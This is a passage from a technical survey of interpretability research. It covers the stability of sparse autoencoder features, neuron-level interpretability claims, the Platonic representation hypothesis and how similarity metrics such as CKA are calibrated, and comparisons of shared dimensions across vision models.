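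Even by this fairly lenient standard, two autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared only 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features still made sense to people. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could tell with high accuracy which passages activated it. The most similar feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder would have missed the citation feature, while one who trained only the first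 might have been too sure that it belonged to the network.

Overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the weights agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that seeds shared over 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the network uses.

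Low overlap could mean that the unshared features are noise, or that different seeds describe the same structure in different terms. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to find out which. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature from one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, though the model and dictionary differed and the test for a match was looser. Few features were near that average, because many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

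Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting random sets of stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting unstable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features because those activate less often. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details, while stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic descriptions of unstable features, against 11.3% for stable ones.

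The unstable features were also less arbitrary than they looked individually, because their directions changed from run to run but stayed within roughly the same subspace. A subspace can be divided into directions in many ways, as with the size and brightness of the grey discs and the plane for the days of the week in Llama. But by one measure, the shared subspace takes up around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features, so knowing it narrows down the possible features only a little.

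These results make it more likely that the stable features are parts of the network. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries mainly from features that recurred across seeds, and after some further training these reconstructed the activations almost as well as a standard dictionary. But the training method biased all 96 autoencoders in the same way. If the penalty favours a single "blue sphere" feature over separate "round" and "blue" features, it will do so with every seed, so a feature can recur every time and still come from the method.

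### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A more demanding test is to apply the autoencoder to an untrained network. The network has learned no concepts, so any the autoencoder finds must come from the data, the architecture or the method.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on copies with random weights. A language model then explained each sampled feature, using examples of text that activated it. To score each explanation, they gave it to a language model along with passages in which certain words were marked, and asked whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature.

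For the larger models, the explanations scored about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were often similar too. The scores still measured something, because they fell to near chance in another control that replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh random noise. They also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

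The control suggests that the features can come from the text itself. A network with random weights still starts by turning the same word into the same numbers each time, and later layers don't completely scramble them, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word "river". The explanation "the word river" is correct and predicts the feature's activations well, although the network has learned nothing about rivers. Text is also sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve or even increase this sparsity.

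The features did differ in the variety of words they responded to. In the trained networks, this variety grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features tracked more abstract properties. In the random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few words. The autoencoders had therefore picked up something that training produced, but the usual scores didn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues also mention a study of chess-playing models, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Useful chess concepts such as a fork don't correspond to a single symbol in the input, so a random network can't simply pass them along.

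This result undermines the common argument that a network must have human-like concepts because most of the features found in it have good explanations. It doesn't weaken the evidence from interventions, such as those on the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### The return to neurons

Researchers can find a neuron without using a second network. Neurons therefore appeal to those who worry that the concepts they find come from the method, provided that the neurons turn out to be meaningful.

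Most of the relevant neurons are in a transformer's MLP blocks, which alternate with blocks that move information between words. All the blocks read from and write to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A neuron computes its activation by applying a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of those numbers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that the neuron then multiplies one fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. The activation can change the vector's length or reverse its direction, but the result always lies along the same line.

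The nonlinear rule makes the neurons' axes special because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If one first rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the same point becomes (1.41, 0), which the rule leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore affects the result. In the residual stream, where networks mostly add things up, rotating the axes changes almost nothing if the surrounding weights undo the rotation.

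Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons had treated neurons unfairly by looking at the output of a whole MLP block, after the neurons' contributions have been mixed together. They looked at the neurons themselves. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to match "secretaries". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average values. They then measured

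faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m is how strongly the model favours the right form of the verb over the wrong one, with only the chosen neurons kept, with none kept and with the full model. If the full model favours "have" over "has" by 4 units, the model with no neurons kept by 0 and the model with the chosen neurons by 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, removing the chosen neurons and checking that the preference disappeared.

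About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and a set of neurons could be as small as an equally good set of autoencoder features. The mixed outputs required around a hundred times as many units. Part of the improvement came from a more accurate estimate of each neuron's effect. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that handled single steps, such as going from the city to the state, and altering these neurons changed the answer.

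The tasks were narrow, and a small set of neurons isn't necessarily understandable. But the result removes a major reason for preferring autoencoders, which was that the network's computation seemed to be spread across too many neurons to follow.

### Neurons with one main job

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped present that evidence. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the new explanation that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. Cammarata attributes the messiest neurons of InceptionV1 mainly to an outdated architecture and weak tools. With newer design features and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in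 its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata finds that when there are too few neurons for every concept, each neuron covers a broader category, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining cars with something unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI explained only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to neurons that start detecting related patterns during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

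The estimate comes from preliminary audits, but Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims more systematically in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. For each word, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

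Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. From a description alone, a language model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, although the researchers say some are genuinely polysemantic.

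The detection result is weaker than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron. Suppose a description fits 95% of the passages that activate a neuron and 5% of those that don't. If one passage in a thousand activates the neuron, 98% of the passages that fit the description won't activate it. Telling a passage about Colorado from one about Utah is also much harder than telling it from a recipe or a piece of code. The repair test is better evidence, since it depends on how strongly the neuron activates on each word and how the rest of the network uses that activation.

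Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one of the Gospels. The neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, which connects inputs that otherwise look unrelated. An automated description of what activates this neuron didn't mention John.

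Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one passage and an unrelated one in another. The J-lens, the tool that translates contributions into words, also introduces some error. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that it averages over many positions in a text, some of them noisy enough to corrupt the result.

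Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that networks probably pack extra features into the residual stream, which needs compression much more than MLP neurons do. They probably don't pack extra features into the neurons as well, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If this is right, Cammarata can be largely correct about neurons while autoencoders remain useful for the residual stream.

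### Who decides what counts as one thing

The figure of 90% depends on what counts as a single job. Someone interested in the next word would treat "John" as one concept even when it refers to both a saint and a piece of software, while someone interested in religion would not. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with such decisions, for example whether to group similar idioms in two languages, but doubts that much in interpretability depends on them. Cammarata thinks it matters more whether things share a neuron for a reason.

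That may be enough for understanding how a network works, but the decisions matter a great deal for judging whether its concepts match human ones. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars because they share a V shape, it represents neither cats nor cars.

Weak activations raise the same problem. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. The neuron represents a famous ship only if the weak activations are ignored; otherwise it represents something vaguer that people would struggle to name. Human categories also have clear examples and borderline cases, so the weak responses don't necessarily make the neuron less human-like. But the neuron could differ most from people's idea of the Titanic in its weak responses, and a test that discards them would miss the difference.

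Tigges and colleagues offer a principled reason to concentrate on strong activations, which is that the model's predictions depend mostly on them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that this reason rests on one model. It measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep for each word to stop the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-expert models, though by only 40% in one of them.

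In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, every word passes through one shared expert, which they had left intact. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Neurons in experts may also look more specialised than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the words with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as they did within the experts. Some of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from the sorting, but inneratom-ai hadn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

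A model could use 286,000 neurons for each word even if each neuron had only one function, so this doesn't show that neurons have several unrelated functions. It does show that explaining a single prediction might require mentioning hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if we can name what each one does. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

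The choice of test data may also affect which concepts are found. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that an explanation is most valuable where a model meets something unfamiliar. The paper proposes tests on nonsense text, on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt and on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. A neuron labelled "Colorado" from ordinary web text might do something quite different on such inputs. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare second role connected with tornadoes, which a smaller sample could easily have missed.

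Some contrary evidence comes from older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the principal components of the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. This could be consistent with Cammarata's account, which attributes messy neurons to older architectures. But some researchers still think neurons in current networks are worth splitting into parts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a neuron's weights into components by searching for directions that align strongly with a small part of the model's vocabulary.

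Specialists disagree about how much has changed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. Hilton's estimate doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still understand very little about how the neurons produce an answer together.

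### What a name establishes

People can name things that aren't human concepts. "Blue cubes and red spheres" is a short, exact description of oddness, and a language model given it could predict an oddness neuron's activations perfectly. The neuron would be fully interpretable by the tests that Tigges and colleagues used, yet nobody groups objects that way. The neuron that went from "iy" to "do it yourself" is a milder case from a real model. People can follow the connection, but the neuron doesn't match any idea they had before looking at it.

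The tools also favour concepts that people already have words for. Language models trained on human text write most of the descriptions. The J-lens expresses a neuron's contribution in words from the model's vocabulary, and Avrahamy and colleagues search for components that line up with that vocabulary. A concept that has no word may show up as the nearest word or as noise, so a high success rate with these tools is weaker evidence about unfamiliar concepts than about familiar ones.

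Labels can describe each part of a network accurately and still give the wrong idea of how the parts fit together. In Kumar and colleagues' example of a network that counts bricks and apples separately, the neurons might all have clear labels, such as "number of bricks" and "number of apples". An audit would find every neuron interpretable, yet the network would have no concept of number. To detect this, someone would have to test whether the same part of the network counts both bricks and apples, and also new things such as chickens.

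The neuron studies make one version of the sceptical view, that networks mix unrelated things arbitrarily, much less likely. If they did, a model couldn't use short descriptions to predict a neuron's activations well enough to repair most of the damage from removing it. On ordinary text, at least, the parts of current language models seem to respond to regularities that people can recognise once they are pointed out. This fits Wentworth's expectation that unfamiliar concepts will mostly be ones people could learn, but it also fits the rival explanation that models trained on human text pick up the divisions already present in it.

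Unnamed parts of a network are just as hard to interpret. In the rotated representation, neither neuron has a simple label, although the network represents shape and colour cleanly. An unexplained neuron may be one axis of a familiar concept, a fragment of several, or part of a concept that people don't have. Cammarata's unexplained 2–4% could include all three, and counting those neurons doesn't show which kinds are present.

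## Whether different networks arrive at the same concepts

Studies of neurons and sparse autoencoders mostly examine one network at a time. If a network's parts reflect the structure of the world rather than accidents of its training, networks with different designs and data should end up with the same parts. Researchers have mostly tested the weaker claim that different networks treat the same things as similar, which is easier to measure.

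### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow larger and more capable, regardless of their design or the kind of data they learn from. They think the networks are approaching a single statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks reconstruct the world that produced them.

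Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a network that must do more tasks has fewer options. Second, a large network can represent more functions than a small one, so it is more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Third, deep networks favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias grows with network size. These are good reasons to expect the range of solutions to narrow, but they don't show that it narrows to one, because some representations do every task equally well, as the two descriptions of the grey discs did.

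They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. Certain networks learn by telling apart things that occur close together from things that don't. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to two observations a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9. Pictures of two events coincide as often as captions of them do, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities. But real captions leave things out, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", so Huh and colleagues expect real networks to agree only to the extent that their data carry the same information.

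Huh and colleagues found the trends the hypothesis predicts. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike. When they compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the better language models agreed more with the vision models. But the highest agreement score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

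There is less evidence from other kinds of model. *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, from Imperial College London, reports that seven independently trained models of how atoms interact all arrange the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on networks that predict the results of actions, although these are closest to what most people would call a world model.

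### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because the networks' layers may differ in size and the fifth number in one need not mean the same thing as the fifth in the other. Instead, they compare which inputs each network represents as similar. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

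Suppose that two networks each represent six words by a single number.

| Network | Dog | Wolf | Salmon | Trout | Oak | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Huh and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour agreement. A word's score is the fraction of its k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, and the overall score is the average over all words. With k = 1, networks A and B get a perfect score of 1, because in both of them dog is nearest to wolf, salmon to trout and oak to birch. With k = 3, dog's neighbours are wolf, salmon and trout in A but wolf, oak and birch in B, so dog scores one third.

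Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities. One first subtracts the average position, 10.5, from every word's position. The similarity of two words is then the product of their positions. For dog and salmon it is −10.5 × −0.5 = 5.25 in A and −10.5 × 9.5 = −99.75 in B. (With more than one activation per word, one adds up the products.) If Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the similarities of words i and j in the two networks,

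CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional. Here it is 0.25, because fish are closer to dogs than trees are in one network, while trees are closer in the other. So the same two networks can look identical on one measure and quite different on another.

### How much of the similarity survives closer checks

Similarity scores, like the accuracy of probes, need a null baseline. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated points are nearly all at right angles to each other, so a wide network tends to represent each item as similar only to itself. Two wide networks can get a high CKA just because both do this. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 chances to get a high score by chance.

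To remove both effects, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the data so that, for example, a picture of a dog was paired with the caption for a bridge. They repeated the entire comparison on many such shuffles, including the search for the best layers, and found the score c that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is

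(s − c) / (1 − c)

where s is the score on the correctly paired data, and anything below c counts as zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic growth in CKA with model size. The correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. On shuffled data, nearest-neighbour agreement is about k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, or 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 pictures, however wide the networks are. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart things are, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

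Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then questioned the agreement on neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so both networks match it with another vehicle. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. As they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, agreement on the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still about 800 times the chance level, but the two models share less than one neighbour in a hundred. Agreement between two vision models held steady as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't by itself lower the score.

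When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Richer captions and stronger language models didn't remove this difference. The main evidence for convergence is that agreement rises with language ability, but this rise levelled off in recent models.

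*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with each other, while models with random weights had 0.864. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the architecture rather than from learning. However, they report uncalibrated scores, and every model they list has layers with more dimensions than there were problems, which is when CKA is most inflated. If untrained networks spread their activations over more dimensions than trained ones, chance alone would give them higher scores. The result still shows that a high CKA isn't evidence of shared learning unless it is compared with a baseline.

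In the same study, trained models were much more alike in the layers before a correct answer became detectable (0.875) than in the later ones (0.274). The models seem to encode a problem more similarly than they process it afterwards. The similarity may also be shallow. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that concepts related by topic formed robust clusters in three of four language models, while synonyms did so in only one. This suggests that the similarity partly reflects which words occur together in text.

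Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of using a local or global measure from the effect of using distances by adding a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. For the six words, network A's tree runs dog–wolf–salmon–trout–oak–birch and network B's runs dog–wolf–oak–birch–salmon–trout. They share three of their five links, so the overlap is 0.6.

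In real vision and language models, this overlap also remained after calibration and generally grew with the models' capacity. You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the networks. If a link is twice as long in one network as in the other, the mildest setting counts it as half a link and the strictest counts it as almost nothing. As the setting became stricter, the growth with capacity flattened, both for trees and for neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which things are related, even globally, but much less on the distances between them.

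The global part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. The three shared links in the example (dog–wolf, salmon–trout and oak–birch) are all of this kind, so the tree overlap adds nothing to the nearest-neighbour result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links between real vision and language models. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but they had no established trend with size.

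Shi and colleagues also argue that calibration can remove a real global trend. On shuffled data, the expected CKA of two layers is

√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

where D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the layers spread their activations. With 1,024 items this comes to about 0.10 if both layers have 100 effective dimensions, and about 0.29 if both have 300. Now suppose that a small model's best match with a vision model is 0.40 and a large model's is 0.50, and that the widest-spread layers have 100 effective dimensions in the small comparison and 300 in the large one. Calibration takes the small model's score to about 0.33 and the large model's to about 0.29, so the order reverses. This happens even if the best match comes from other layers, with few effective dimensions and little inflation, because the shuffled search picks out whichever layers score highest by chance.

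In the first LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between global similarity and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend. So it's still unclear whether global similarity grows with scale.

They read the fall in agreement that Koepke and colleagues found as at least partly a change of scale, because a picture's ten nearest neighbors among 15 million pictures are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024. This is compatible with the original conclusion. Vision and language models agree on coarse groupings but disagree on finer distinctions within them.

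### What similarity scores leave out

Even a perfect similarity score wouldn't show that two networks have the same concepts. Rotating a network's activations doesn't change the distances between them, so it doesn't change nearest neighbours, spanning trees or CKA either. If one network described the grey discs by size and brightness and another used the rotated pair of properties, their similarity would be exactly 1, but their concepts would differ. The idealised proof has the same limit, because it establishes only what the similarities would be.

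The example of the cubes and spheres also shows that CKA is a poor measure of whether a representation has separate parts. The table compares the aligned representation, which stores shape and colour on separate axes, with four alternatives.

| Compared with | Does it have separate parts? | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| The same axes | Yes, shape and colour | 1 |
| Axes rotated by 45 degrees | Yes, but not one per neuron | 1 |
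| One slot for each combination | No | 0.82 |
| Shape and oddness | Yes, but only shape is the same | 0.50 |

The representation without separate parts scores higher than the one built from shape and oddness because it keeps all the similarities that come from shape and colour. A score of 0.82 would look like strong evidence of agreement. A low score can also mislead. Shi and colleagues prove, for a simple model, that two networks trained with different objectives can rank all distances in the same order and still never reach a CKA of 1, because one objective compresses the large distances.

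*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests how concepts and similarity might be connected. In its model, each thing has a few attributes out of a long list, and a network represents it as a weighted sum of directions, one per attribute. Things that share many attributes are near neighbours, so each thing has the same near neighbours in all good networks. The distances between things still differ because each network weights the attributes differently. This matches the pattern Gröger and colleagues found.

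To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of many models. The resulting sets of features often agreed more across models than the original activations did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if networks learn a shared structure and their errors shrink as they see more examples. But the agreement scores again compare patterns of similarity, so they don't show that individual features match, which researchers would have to test by comparing the features directly.

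### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

The most thorough comparison of parts so far comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They ran 162 vision models with a wide range of designs, training tasks and data sets on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they used the activations in the second-to-last layer to calculate the similarity of every pair of photographs, from 0 to 1, and put the results in a table S.

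They then looked for a list of 50 numbers for each photograph, none of them negative, that would reproduce the table. If W holds these lists as its rows, the aim is

S ≈ W Wᵀ

so the similarity of two photographs is the sum of the products of their numbers. Each of the 50 columns is a dimension, and a photograph's number says how strongly it belongs to that dimension.

The ban on negative numbers mostly solves the rotation problem. Suppose the dimensions are "animal" and "food", and a dog is (1, 0), an apple (0, 1) and a cooked salmon (0.7, 0.7). Turning the axes by 45 degrees would preserve all the similarities but give the apple (−0.71, 0.71), which isn't allowed. The ban therefore favours "animal" and "food" over mixtures of them. Like the sparsity penalty for autoencoders, it is an assumption about what concepts are like, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss features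 in superposition and features that work at several levels of abstraction.

All the models processed the same photographs, so their dimensions can be compared directly. For each pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the 50 dimensions one to one to maximize total agreement, measured as the squared cosine of the angle between two columns. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for what it would score if the photographs were shuffled.

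Scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis on a single model from different starting points, the typical agreement was only 0.84, so the top score of 0.54 is about 64% of the realistic maximum. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near the bottom, which suggests that the shared dimensions come from training. Untrained language models, by contrast, have high CKA with each other.

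To find out what the dimensions represent, the researchers asked people whether the 64 photographs with the highest numbers on each of 1,059 representative dimensions shared a kind of object or meaning, a visual appearance, both or neither. The most common answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had a shared meaning, with or without a shared appearance. The individual judgements were fairly noisy, with the typical rater agreeing with the majority 67% of the time, but a measure that needs no raters gave a similar result. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object, which differ in things like colour, texture and viewpoint.

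People can recognise nearly all the dimensions that these vision models share, so the test found little evidence that networks converge on concepts humans lack. But it was unlikely to reveal such concepts, because its photographs show everyday objects sorted by human categories, and the models learned mostly from pictures that people had chosen and for tasks that people care about.

Looking only at the shared, recognisable dimensions would also miss a large part of how each model organises its pictures. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and measured how much less accurately the rest reproduced the model's similarity table. The loss of accuracy had almost no correlation (0.01) with the removed dimension's universality, so dimensions peculiar to one model matter about as much to its similarities as shared ones do. Some of the unrecognisable dimensions may be fragments or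 mixtures created by the limit of 50 dimensions, but the models' similarities still depend on whatever those dimensions capture.

Universality was almost uncorrelated with a model's number of parameters (0.08) and its accuracy at naming objects (−0.04). A model's architecture had no statistically significant effect, and training on a much larger set of labelled images made no difference. These results don't fit easily with the idea that networks converge as they become more capable, although a model's average universality over 50 dimensions measures something different from its agreement on neighbours.

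Networks with narrow training had low universality, which is consistent with the argument from many tasks. In a group of 25 networks with the same design, each learned a single task, such as removing noise from an image or recognising objects. Average scores for different types of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, well below the typical 0.22, and were highest for tasks that involved recognising objects or scenes. In another small group, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10.

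Mahner and colleagues then tested whether the shared dimensions also resemble biological vision. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that responds to objects, of two macaque monkeys, and a large dataset in which people chose the odd one out of three objects. Models with more universal dimensions predicted both better, with correlations across models of 0.74 for the monkeys and 0.76 for the people. Because the models also differ in many other ways, a comparison within each model is more convincing. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted the monkey recordings better than the other half did. It also matched people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The difference is reliable but small, and both halves are far from reproducing human choices.

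They also examined nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgements of similarity. Universality rose in eight of them, meaning that those models became more like other models. This suggests that what models share with each other overlaps with what they share with people.

### Matching features one by one

Fifty dimensions are too few for concepts as specific as "tabby cat" or "bicycle bell". Sparse autoencoders can provide thousands of features, but Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starts may share fewer than half of them. If features from two networks don't match, the cause may therefore be the autoencoders rather than the networks. Researchers try to avoid this by training the autoencoders for several networks together, in a way that pushes them toward the same features.

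Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, point out that such methods have two different goals under the same name. Translation succeeds if network B's dictionary can turn a description of a picture in network A's features into B's activations for that picture. Concept consistency requires the two networks' descriptions to match, so that feature 12, for example, is active in both for the same pictures.

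The two goals would be equivalent if different descriptions always produced different activations. This isn't true of sparse autoencoders, because their dictionaries are much longer than the lists of activations they describe. For example, suppose both dictionaries contain "round", "blue" and "blue sphere". Network A's autoencoder might describe a blue sphere as "round" plus "blue", and B's dictionary would turn this into the correct activations. But B's own autoencoder might describe the same object with the single item "blue sphere". Translation would work perfectly even though the two descriptions share no features.

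In practice, when Dhimoila and colleagues trained autoencoders for one goal, they didn't reliably get the other. They also tried to align networks by matching only the overall distribution of features, without telling the autoencoders which activations came from the same input. On real networks, this failed to match individual inputs, but adding correct pairs for as little as 1% of the data restored the match. The failure is a reason to be cautious about inferring shared concepts from similar feature statistics.

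The combined method, which trains for both goals, matched or outperformed earlier methods on those methods' own tests. In a separate study, participants saw the pictures that most strongly activated a feature in one network and had to choose the matching set from another network. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for features trained without any alignment, so the scores track a similarity that people can see.

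These matches show that one dictionary of recognisable features can describe two networks. They are weaker evidence that the networks would have the same parts if nobody had trained for agreement, since the method rewards a common description and its designers assume that a common set of concepts exists. A fairer test would hold that reward fixed and measure how much of each network's activity the common features leave out. It would also need to check whether changing a matched feature has the same effect in both networks, because they could use a shared feature for different things.

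## How closely the concepts of AI models match those of people

Even if different networks form the same concepts, those concepts may not be human ones. Researchers compare models with people more directly by giving models the tasks that psychologists use to study human concepts. The results mean little without a human ceiling, which is the best score a model could get given how much people disagree with each other.

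### Categories and their typical members

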